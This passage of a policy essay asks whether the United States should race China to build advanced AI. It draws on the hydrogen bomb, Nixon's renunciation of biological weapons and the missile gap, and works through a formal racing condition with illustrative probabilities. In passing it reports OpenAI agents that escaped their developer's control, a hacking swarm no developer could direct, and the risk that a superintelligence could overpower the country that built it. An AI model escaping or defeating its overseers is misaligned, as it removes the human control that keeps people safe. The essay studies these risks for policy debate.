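Bundy found York's case persuasive technically but not politically. If a president had renounced the bomb and the Soviets had then appeared to make a breakthrough, he would have suffered severe political damage at home. Bundy thought Truman had decided correctly on the evidence before him. A president who restrained AI companies would run a similar political risk, even if China then took only a short and harmless lead.

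Bundy complained that nobody had offered Truman a third choice, an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test hydrogen bombs. Neither country could be sure of having the weapon without a test, and each could detect the other's tests from abroad, so the agreement would have needed no inspectors. Fermi and Rabi had proposed something close to this, but there is no record that anyone asked them to elaborate. In 1952 the science adviser Vannevar Bush urged Acheson to postpone the Mike test so that the two countries could try for such an agreement. Hirsch and Mathews report that Bush later called the refusal to try a grave error.

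Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed to a ban, and there is reason to doubt it. Ferguson (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits on nuclear arms until they had caught up, which is why the main agreements came only in the 1970s. Even so, Truman would have lost little by proposing a ban, since American scientists could have continued their theoretical work while they waited for an answer.

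Scientists changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb more than the story of Oppenheimer against its supporters suggests. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) sets aside York's alternative history and traces these changes. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the bomb, then called the Super, during the war, opposed it in late 1945, and supported it again by 1947. By the end of 1949, they agreed about how terrible the weapon was but disagreed about the argument from rivalry. Oppenheimer opposed building it even if the Soviets did, while Fermi reluctantly concluded that America would have to follow in that case.

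### How the hydrogen bomb compares with AI

Premise 2 held in part. The Soviets were determined to build a hydrogen bomb, but they probably would not have been first even if America had waited. Premise 1 held only in York's worst case, in which America loses its whole three-year lead. Premise 3 failed, because America did not dominate the Soviet Union during the three years when it was the only country to have tested a true hydrogen bomb, even though it also had a much larger nuclear arsenal. A Soviet government might have used a lead more aggressively, but it would have faced the American atomic bombs that the advisory committee was counting on.

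York's conclusion depends on how slowly countries built nuclear weapons. Five months mattered little when a country needed years to produce an arsenal. A company that finishes training an AI model can run many copies of it at once, so a five-month lead could matter much more. The United States also had a dependable way to retaliate in 1949, and it isn't clear that older AI models would protect a country from much better ones. Both differences make the case for waiting weaker for AI than it was for the bomb.

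Easy copying, by contrast, makes a lead harder to keep. The Soviets stole a great deal. *Notes on Dark Sun*, about Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of mostly American secret reports in his department's safes. But stolen information could be misleading. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the American design Fuchs had known was wrong on every important point, and that the Soviets would have failed if they had followed it. An AI company that distils a rival's model can immediately test whether the copy works. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months, whereas the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years.

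The hydrogen bomb also belonged to governments. Truman could have stopped the American programme with an order, and no company would have lost customers. AI companies need to sell their products, and competitors can study whatever they sell. Restraint therefore costs AI companies revenue, whereas restraint on the bomb would have saved the government money, and advances in AI are harder to keep from rivals than advances in the bomb were.

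Strauss wrote that the danger of the hydrogen bomb "does not reside in its physical nature but in human behavior". Physicists had worried about its physical nature during the war, when rough calculations by Edward Teller, the bomb's most persistent advocate, suggested that it might ignite light elements in the earth's crust. Better calculations in 1942 removed that fear, so a country could build the bomb without expecting it to act on its own. Nobody has a comparable calculation for advanced AI. The catastrophe term on the right side of the racing condition therefore mostly represented the risk of war in 1949, but for AI it also includes loss of control. In this respect, Truman had a better case for racing than an American president has today.

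### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stockpile, and would limit its research to defence. He extended the policy to toxins the following February. He did not make any of this conditional on Soviet restraint.

Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had nuclear ones. Germs act slowly and unpredictably, and the United States could deter an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation instead. His advisers also worried that because biological weapons are cheaper than nuclear ones, further American research might show poorer countries how to acquire a means of mass killing. That would have reduced the advantage the United States held as the country with the largest nuclear arsenal.

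The renunciation helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which came into force in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and shared responsibility for looking after it with the United States and Britain. The convention has no inspection system.

The Soviet leadership then broke the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that used new methods of molecular biology to develop more dangerous agents. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. They prepared to produce anthrax, plague and smallpox in quantity, and they worked on bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. Western governments suspected a programme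 but did not grasp its size until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Anyone who says that a rival will exploit American restraint can point to this case. After the United States stopped, the Soviet Union promised to stop too, then secretly expanded its work for more than 15 years.

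It is less certain that American restraint caused the expansion. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better. If Soviet leaders thought the same, they were trying to keep up with a rival rather than exploit its absence, and would probably have expanded the programme whatever Nixon did. Strauss had predicted in 1949 that the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation. Twenty years later the United States made a real one and destroyed the weapons, but the people working on the Soviet programme did not believe it.

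### What the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet Union became the clear leader in biological weapons and gained very little from it. It did not use them against the United States, and there is no sign that it won a concession in any dispute because of them. It could hardly have threatened anyone with them, because a threat would have revealed that it was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. The American nuclear arsenal deterred an open attack. The programme took scientists and money from a country that could not easily spare them, and it did not prevent the Soviet collapse in 1991.

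The secret Soviet biological weapons programme also killed Soviet citizens. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The accident gives some support to people who fear careless developers more than Chinese domination, since it happened in the country that carried on in secret. But it does not show that the world would have been safer if the United States had kept up its own programme, which could have had accidents too.

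A defender of premise 3 can reply that the weapons were never tested in a war between the superpowers. Soviet planners did intend to use them in an all-out war, where the weapons might have killed a great many people who had survived the nuclear attacks. But those deaths would not have let the Soviet Union win, because its own cities would have been destroyed too.

Premises 1 and 2 held for biological weapons, since the United States gave up its whole offensive programme and the Soviet Union moved far ahead. Premise 3 failed, because the balance of power hardly changed. Premise 4 could not justify racing, because the Soviet lead did the United States little harm.

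The comparison with AI is weakest on what a country would give up. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his generals did not much need and which had no other use. AI is useful in nearly every industry as well as in war, so a country that gave it up would lose much more, and a rival that kept it could become richer as well as better armed. A country could also benefit from AI without keeping it secret. But both technologies can harm the country that develops them, and knowledge from one country's laboratories can help others do damage. Those were two good reasons for the United States to stop in 1969 even though the Soviet Union did not.

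### The German bomb and the missile gap

In other cases the rival was much further behind than Americans believed. The United States began its atomic bomb project for fear that Germany would build a bomb first. The fear was reasonable, since two German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in 1938. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb could not be built in time to affect the war, and German physicists went on with small-scale reactor research. They still had no working reactor when Germany surrendered.

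In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found captured papers indicating that Germany had no bomb within reach, but the American project continued. Galison and Bernstein write that virtually no scientist challenged it before Germany's defeat, and that the work had gained its own momentum. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he learned there was no German bomb to fear. The United States used the finished weapons on Japan, which had not been its rival in the race.

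Premise 2 was therefore false about Germany, but starting the bomb project could still have been reasonable, because a German bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one could justify a large effort. The more useful lesson for AI is that a government should keep checking whether its rival is racing, and decide beforehand what to do if the rival is not.

Fear of a missile gap began with Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957 on a rocket able to carry a warhead to America. American forecasters expected the Soviets to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960. In September 1961, American intelligence used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States had been ahead all along, including during the period that Thiessen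 uses as an example of a lost lead it could win back by building faster.

Americans have also underestimated their rivals. In 1945 most atomic scientists in the United States expected the Soviets to need four or five years to build a fission bomb. York notes that the Soviets took four years and six weeks from the first American test, yet nearly every official in Washington was surprised, because they thought the Soviet Union was technologically backward. The advisory committee doubted that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, but they had one in six years.

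Officials exaggerated the German and Soviet missile programmes out of fear and underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb out of contempt. Governments can measure AI progress better than they could measure these weapons, because they can test the models that Chinese companies release. If Beijing kept its best models private, American estimates would depend more on the kind of intelligence that produced the missile gap.

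## Would a lead in AI be decisive?

For three years the United States was the only country that had tested a true hydrogen bomb, yet it did not dominate the Soviet Union. Premise 3 depends on a lead in AI mattering more than that. The main reason to think it would is that AI can help build better AI, whereas a bomb can't help design the next one.

### Domination and lesser gains

Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a decisive strategic advantage must be enough for "complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) name two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because even a much weaker country is fairly safe from conquest as long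 as it can destroy its enemy's cities.

Most of what people hope to gain from a lead falls well short of being decisive. Faster growth makes a country richer, and better weapons improve its chances in a war. Anthropic argues that the countries leading in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. An America that wrote the world's AI standards would have real influence but could not make Beijing obey. Mateusz also imagines a country strong enough to win a war against all its rivals together, though with sizeable losses. Such a country would usually rather bargain than fight.

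### From a few months to world domination

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the fullest case that a short lead could be decisive. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research, and progress becomes so fast that a few months separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. The leader then runs billions of copies as scientists and engineers, many of them working on weapons. Aschenbrenner expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. The leader uses these advances before its rival catches up.

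He describes several ways to do that, and each has its own requirements:

| Route | What the leader would do | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Shut down the rival's forces by superhuman hacking | The attacker can reach the systems that matter, and the rival's own AI cannot protect or restore them in time |
| New weapons | Overwhelm the rival with drone swarms, engineered diseases or weapons nobody has thought of yet | The designs work with little testing, and factories can produce them in quantity where quantity matters |
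| Defeat of the nuclear deterrent | Find and disable submarines and mobile launchers, then shoot down whatever the rival still fires | Almost complete success at the first attempt |

The AI must also obey its owners throughout, and the government must be willing to attack, or convincingly threaten to, before its lead runs out.

Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. With a lead of 20 to 30 years, the coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people, against tens of thousands of Iraqi dead. If a century of technological progress took ten years, a lead of two to three years would match the coalition's.

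America's current lead in AI models is much shorter. At that speed, an eight-month lead would be worth less than seven years of normal progress in military technology. For it to be worth 20 to 30 years, military technology would have to advance 30 to 45 times as fast as normal. A four-month lead would require 60 to 90 times the normal speed.

Many experts think a tenfold acceleration is plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A thirtyfold acceleration is a much stronger claim, especially for weapons that someone has to build and test.

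The Gulf War is also an odd model for domination, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later war in Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Those wars show that strength does not easily turn into political control, but they are weaker evidence that a stronger country would fail if it only wanted to disarm its rival or frighten it into giving way.

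### Would the gap keep growing?

Suppose that AI research becomes ten times as fast once AI reaches a certain level, and that the leader gets there eight months before the follower. In those eight months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 80 months at the old speed. When the follower reaches the same level, it is behind by that much progress, although it is still only eight months behind on the calendar.

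The gap then depends on whether further improvements get harder. If both countries advance at the same speed, the gap stays the same. If improvements get harder, the gap shrinks, and the leader's best moment to act is just before its rival begins to accelerate. The leader continues to pull away only if each improvement makes the next one come faster.

Arbel and Tokson expect AI models to become harder to improve. Each gain in performance has so far taken a much larger increase in compute, and they think chips, industrial capacity and electricity will eventually limit progress. In that case, competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. If electricity became the limit, China would be well placed, since by Aschenbrenner's own estimate it built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

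### Nuclear weapons that survive

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let a country destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, and tiny drones could cross the border undetected and sabotage launchers. Robot-run factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

The attack is difficult because it has to succeed nearly everywhere at once. If a rival has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it destroys all 100 only 37% of the time. Even with a missile defence that stops nine out of ten surviving missiles, the attacker faces a one in ten chance of a nuclear explosion at home. As Katzke and Futerman note, the United States might win an all-out war with China today, but it is not willing to lose a major city to do so.

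The chances might not be independent, because an attack that disabled the whole command system would stop every launcher at once, which is why hacking matters so much. But Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not on a network and would be hard to disrupt that way. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countries could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. AI might also make some nuclear forces easier to protect.

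Rendall and colleagues also give the best reply, which is that people speculating about how a superintelligence would disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason not to treat the probability of such disarmament as zero. But a government cannot use it to work out how long a lead it would need, or when it could safely rely on one.

How long a lead must last depends on what it is used for. Hacking needs no factories, so a lead of months might be enough. Billions of drones and a missile shield would take much longer, because even brilliant designs have to go through procurement and production. Aschenbrenner usually speaks of a lead of a couple of years when he describes complete dominance, but he thinks months could be enough if AI improves explosively.

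### The economic case for staying ahead

Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch argue in ChinaTalk that in a race with no finish line, such as the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, a competitor can reverse its losses but is in danger whenever it falls behind. Their argument does not depend on a sudden victory.

Their first worry is that a country with economically transformative AI would grow faster, and the gap between the two economies would widen every year. They add that large economies tend to win long wars. In the Second World War, Germany and Japan had some of the better weapons early on, but American industry, including its car makers, eventually outproduced them.

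The size of the gap depends on how long China lags behind. Suppose AI raises annual growth from 3% to 30%. If America grew at 30% for a decade while China stayed at 3%, the American economy would become about ten times as large relative to China's. If China reached 30% only eight months after America, America's relative gain would stop at about 17%. A decisive economic advantage would therefore require a lead of many years. A country might gain such a lead by adopting AI faster than a rival with equally good models, but American restraint on training would have little effect on the speed of adoption.

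Prasad and Welch also worry about Taiwan. If China briefly drew level and expected to fall behind again, Xi Jinping might feel he had to attack now or never. They call this pressure "temporal claustrophobia", a phrase from the historian Nick Mulder, who says it affected Japanese leaders before they attacked the United States in 1941. A small, temporary Chinese lead could therefore be dangerous without being decisive. But the same pressure would arise if China saw America about to pull permanently ahead, so the argument gives America as much reason to worry about winning the race as about losing it.

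### Several contests instead of one race

Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of winning the AI race. Because AI spreads easily, they argue, a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, by destroying the rival's ability to do AI research and monitoring it forever, or by forcing it to submit with a credible threat of annihilation. Officials who promise to win the race seldom specify which of these they mean.

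Arbel and Tokson find no lasting commercial advantage in an AI lead either. Customers switch between models according to cost and convenience, and the leading companies change places in the rankings from month to month. Arbel and Tokson admit that the evidence is mixed and that some company may yet find a way to keep its customers.

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), former Pentagon official Colin Kahl argues that the United States and China are competing in many areas at once, including frontier models, computing infrastructure, the technologies and standards the rest of the world adopts, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. The United States has an advantage in compute, but China could lead in spreading cheap models abroad and putting AI into machines. Kahl thinks the likeliest result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads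 in some areas and neither dominates.

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations. Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, says he is sceptical that AI will give a country a decisive strategic advantage, but not sceptical of AI itself. He wants America to build more power stations, revive manufacturing and get companies to use AI, because China might do better once compute is no longer the main constraint. Bauschard asks why Amodei treats model quality as decisive and pays so little attention to minerals, alliances, logistics and the other things that win wars.

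These are strong objections to the idea that today's lead in chatbots and coding tools will bring domination. They are weaker against Aschenbrenner, because he expects AI to become good enough to design the robots and run the factories. A country with such AI might quickly win the other contests too. Arbel and Tokson themselves call the strategic advantages of superintelligence "potentially enormous". The disagreement is mostly about whether one country could be the only one to have superintelligence for long enough.

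### What 2026 adds

Since Arbel and Tokson published their doubts about self-improving AI in May 2026, the evidence has favoured their opponents on that point. By September Amodei was asking for a slowdown, partly because AI was speeding up its own development, a change he saw starting across the industry. The first step in Aschenbrenner's argument has therefore begun, though nobody knows how far the process will go.

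Hacking ability has grown too, as OpenAI's escaped agents showed. In the British and American tests in July, the leading American models took full control of many targets that Kimi K3 could not fully control. This suggests that a lead of months can make a large difference to what a model can break into. The American government is already interested in using this ability. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations.

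None of these targets was a nuclear command system. Even if a swarm of agents took over the internet, as Amodei fears, and did the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage he thinks possible, China would still have its missiles. The swarm he describes would also be outside its developer's control. The incident that best shows the power of AI hacking is also evidence that the country with the most powerful AI might not be able to direct it.

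A lead of the present size probably would not be decisive if AI kept improving at its current pace. It might be decisive if progress accelerated 30-fold or more and superhuman hacking could reach a rival's nuclear forces. The evidence from 2026 has made that acceleration easier to believe than that hacking ability.

### Why a prize worth winning is dangerous to pursue

Katzke and Futerman accept premise 3 for the sake of argument. They conclude that the assumptions behind the race also make it extremely dangerous, in three ways.

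If superintelligence could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would see an American project to build it as a threat to its existence. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping the war would stay limited. In one war game about AI, countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

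If China can steal the research, it keeps pace and America never gets its decisive lead. Good security could prevent that, but attacking might then be China's only way to avoid defeat. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid an attack: China doesn't understand what is at stake, America hides its progress, or China thinks it can win. In the first case, they say, America has no reason to race. They consider the second unlikely because the project would be too big to hide, and the third would mean a very close race with no time to spare for safety.

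An AI that could defeat the armies of great powers could also defeat the country that built it. The very fast progress that a decisive lead requires makes losing control of such an AI more likely.

**Power at home.** Whoever controlled such an AI, perhaps one company or a few officials, would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic America would be better than one led by China. But they doubt that America would stay democratic after winning this way, since it would have built the AI quickly, in secret and without consulting the public.

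Of the three dangers, war depends least on premise 3 being true. China might attack merely because it feared that America's lead was decisive, whereas America would get the benefits of a decisive lead only if it really had one. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft. Both governments could therefore misjudge the balance of power and enter a war expecting to win.

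### How much trust would be enough?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same, so even inspections that are far from perfect could give it enough assurance.

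Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. The United States is on the verge of superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which the United States considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. This is still a trust dilemma, because the United States would stop if it were sure that China would not build superintelligence. But it now has to be more than 90% sure, instead of 11%.

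In this example, a government races when its rival's chance of building superintelligence is higher than its own chance of disaster. Katzke and Futerman describe their three dangers as barriers that a country has to clear in turn. If each carried a 10% risk, the total risk would be 27%, and the 20% chance of a Chinese superintelligence would no longer justify racing. Calling the situation a trust dilemma therefore settles little without an estimate of how dangerous racing is.

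They also assume that governments want above all to survive. A government that wanted to dominate might prefer winning the race to mutual restraint, and it would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. Their hope for verification depends on a superintelligence project being easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because the companies automating AI research also sell AI to businesses, and inspectors would have to examine how they used their models internally.

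### Deterrence by sabotage

If a decisive lead is possible, the threat of sabotage might be enough to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. A country that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. Knowing this, neither the United States nor China would make the attempt.

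Such a threat works only if each country can see roughly how close the other is, do lasting damage in time, and convince the other that it would act. All three are doubtful. Much AI progress now happens inside companies, out of sight. Bombing a data centre doesn't destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and hard to imagine either government going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt the proposal would work in their reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

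Even partly effective sabotage would weaken the case for racing. If China can stop an American project on the verge of dominance, racing won't secure that dominance. American restraint is also less dangerous if America can do the same to China, because it could still act after falling behind. But the threat of sabotage would create a constant risk that one side mistakes an ordinary advance for a bid for dominance and attacks.

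Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not think racing is safe without deterrence. They warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that fear of falling behind could push officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control".

### Where a defender of racing can resist

Katzke and Futerman's "The Manhattan Trap" mostly compares a race with a world in which both countries hold back. People who make the China argument compare a race with a world in which only America holds back. If China carried on alone towards a decisive advantage, there would still be a danger of losing control of its AI, and the United States might be the one tempted to attack. The paper is therefore a good argument for seeking an agreement, but it does not by itself support unilateral restraint.

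Katzke and Futerman's argument also doesn't show that the dangers grow faster than the prize. In the racing condition, a higher probability that a lead is decisive raises the left side. They give good reasons to think it also raises the risk of catastrophe on the right side. But if the left side grew fivefold and the right side threefold, the case for racing would be stronger than before. How the two compare depends partly on how bad each outcome would be.

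A preventive attack may be less likely than they suggest. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, think officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to strike, and the attacker would risk American nuclear retaliation. China's present lack of alarm doesn't necessarily remove the reason to race, either. Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to "wake up" as AI improves, so he could argue that America should get as far ahead as possible before then. But China might wake up because America was about to win, and China would then have the strongest reason to attack.

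Aschenbrenner's best answer is that a lead makes AI safer. He writes that a two-month lead would leave America no margin for safety, whereas a longer one would let it use some of the time to make its AI safe. He suggests that America might need to delay by six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to be sure of controlling its AI. But that delay is itself a form of restraint. It would reduce an eight-month lead to the two months that he considers no margin, and if the lead were only four months, China could pass America.

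The plan also works only if the government would stop when it needed to. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that in military AI "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

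## How bad would Chinese leadership have to be to justify racing?

In his remark about military AI, Hegseth weighs the risk of moving too slowly against the risk of an AI that doesn't do what people intend. Premise 4 requires the same comparison for racing as a whole. Even if Chinese leadership would be terrible, the premise could be false because racing added enough to the chance of something worse. The premise could also be true with fairly mild Chinese leadership, if racing added almost no danger.

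### What the choice is between

Transformer recounts that the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Most Americans would certainly rather win than lose, but a government can only choose a policy, which makes several outcomes more or less likely, including some in which nobody wins. The usual mistake is to compare just two of those outcomes, a world led by China and a world safely led by the United States.

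Suppose racing carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and rules out a decisive Chinese lead. A unilateral slowdown cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15% but creates a 9% chance that China gains a decisive lead and keeps its AI under control. These values, like all the inputs below, are illustrative.

| Outcome | If America races | If America holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 15% |
| Decisive Chinese lead | 0% | 9% |
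| Neither | 80% | 76% |

If a decisive Chinese lead would be as bad as a catastrophe, racing is better, because the total chance of disaster is 20% instead of 24%. If it would be half as bad, holding back is slightly better, because 15% plus half of 9% is 19.5%.

The 9% is the product of the first three probabilities in the condition for racing, a × b × d × L > r × C. The chance that restraint opens a gap China could use (a) is 0.5, the chance that China then takes the lead (b) is 0.6, and the chance that the lead is decisive (d) is 0.3. The fall in the chance of catastrophe (r) is 0.05. Racing is better only when:

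**L > (0.05 ÷ 0.09) × C, or about 0.56 × C**

On these numbers, someone who wants to race has to believe that a decisive Chinese lead would be more than 56% as bad as a catastrophe.

Opponents of racing can make the opposite mistake. They sometimes say it doesn't matter who builds an AI that kills everyone. That is true, but in this example racing ends without catastrophe 80% of the time, and in those cases it could matter a great deal who is ahead.

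The zero in the table also favors racing. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks what advocates of a race would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. If America then let China catch up, it would only have delayed the Chinese threat. To get to zero, America would have to use its lead to stop China from ever gaining a decisive lead of its own, and few advocates explain how they would do that.

### How bad would a decisive Chinese lead be?

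Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or turn on them. Situational Awareness argues that AI could end this dependence. Robots that obey one leader perfectly could replace the soldiers and police, and AI systems could check every citizen for dissent using nearly infallible lie detection. Coups and uprisings would become impossible, so a dictatorship could be permanent for the first time.

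Aschenbrenner prefers democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a society that can notice and correct its mistakes. He says he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and that it might leave other countries alone. But he thinks its record gives little reason for hope, citing the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and the threats against Taiwan. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls the party the regime most able to use AI to entrench authoritarian rule.

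Some of this harm does not depend on China being ahead. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that Amodei himself says the Chinese people are the ones "most likely to suffer from the CCP's AI-enabled repression". Beijing can use AI to watch its own citizens even with models eight months behind, and American racing would not prevent that. L should include only the additional harm from a decisive Chinese lead, such as the domination of other countries or the loss of any outside power that could help bring down the regime.

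L depends heavily on whether the domination would last. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* describes a regime that lasted for millennia as a fate "as bad (or even worse) than extinction". It explains that war, internal resistance and the death of the leader have brought down totalitarian regimes, and that AI might protect a regime from all three. The regime could use a military lead to remove foreign rivals and surveillance to remove domestic ones. A dictator could leave an AI in charge of the army and police, with instructions to pursue his goals after his death.

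The article nevertheless puts the chance of this happening in roughly the next century below 1%. *David Althaus's Shortform* gives the article's figure as about one in 30,000. Althaus thinks the true risk is considerably higher, though he says he hasn't thought much about it. The economist Bryan Caplan has estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand.

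These estimates cover every country and every route to such a regime, so none can be used directly as the probability in premise 4. Calculating L requires the chance that Chinese rule would become permanent if China already had a decisive lead. The closest figure in the article is 5%, for a ruler who has the necessary technology and tries to entrench himself. Suppose that permanent domination is as bad as a catastrophe and temporary domination a tenth as bad. With a 5% chance of permanence, L is about 0.15 of C (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), far below the 0.56 needed to justify racing. The chance of permanence would have to be about 51% for L to reach 0.56.

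The 5% figure is probably too low for this purpose, since 80,000 Hours chose it partly because it expected the rest of the world to resist. A country with a decisive lead would already have overcome much of that resistance. But a government able to entrench itself forever might not try. Anyone who equates a Chinese lead with eternal dictatorship is assuming both that the government could entrench itself and that it would try.

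*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* tentatively expects that people would live fairly well under CCP rule, partly because a regime that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to police what people say. It concedes that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed even when they were secure. Its main concern is that a closed society might stop making moral progress, since concern for women, minorities and animals has grown through open argument. The essay cites democratic Taiwan as evidence that the problem is the system of government, not Chinese culture.

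On this view L could be large even if few people suffered, because a merely comfortable future would fall far short of the best possible one. If the catastrophe is extinction, and extinction counts as zero, L exceeds 0.56 of C when the Chinese-led future is worth less than 44% of the American-led one. But the comparison must use the American-led future that racing would probably produce, which could also fall far short of the best.

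The evidence about values is thin. One reader of the essay, whose family had suffered under the Chinese Communist Party, said they might slightly prefer a Chinese-led future to an American-led one, but thought both terribly risky. Another reader reported a survey in which 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10% to 14% of Americans, but warned that online surveys are unreliable on such abstract questions.

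### What racing would put at risk

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks superintelligent AI could kill all humans within our lifetimes. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) says he wants the United States and China to join other countries in stopping it. If he is right, C is the same whichever country loses control.

The condition depends on r, the amount by which American restraint would lower the chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain unless both countries stop must also think r is small, because stopping only one of them would achieve little. If American restraint lowered the probability from 99% to 98%, r would be only 0.01. The most pessimistic people therefore have a very strong case for a treaty but a weak one for a unilateral pause, unless the pause would help bring about the treaty.

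Published estimates of r vary widely. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that loss of control is more likely than not under present conditions, and that even under his team's Plan A there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The difference is at least 35 percentage points, but Plan A is a deal that binds both countries. In Gan's simulation, a one-year American pause spent on safety research reduced the risk by 51 points if the first country to finish ended the danger, and by five points if the danger lasted until both had finished. The starting value of 0.05 matches the less favourable result.

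r already includes the danger of a war provoked by the race, but the concentration of power in America must be counted separately. Kokotajlo observes that no president could use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, whereas superintelligence would be useful in a domestic power struggle as well as against foreign enemies. If racing added two percentage points to the chance of a dictatorship at home that was as bad as Chinese domination, the net reduction in risk from racing would fall from nine points to seven. L would then have to exceed 0.71 of C to justify racing.

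People can agree on every probability and still disagree about L. Katzke and Futerman assume that a government cares above all about its own survival. Such a government would treat Chinese domination and human extinction as equally bad, and on the starting values it would race. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton's response to the fear that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending mankind. He gave extinction so much more weight than subjugation that he would have refused to race at almost any realistic values of a, b and d.

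### Which inputs change the answer?

The table below shows the effect of changing one starting value at a time. The last two columns show the better policy for someone who thinks a decisive Chinese lead would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe (L is 0.9 of C) and for someone who thinks it would be a quarter as bad.

| Change from the starting values | L must exceed | If L is 0.9 of C | If L is 0.25 of C |
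|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 of C | Race | Hold back |
| a falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 1.39 | Hold back | Hold back |
| a rises to 0.8 | 0.35 | Race | Hold back |
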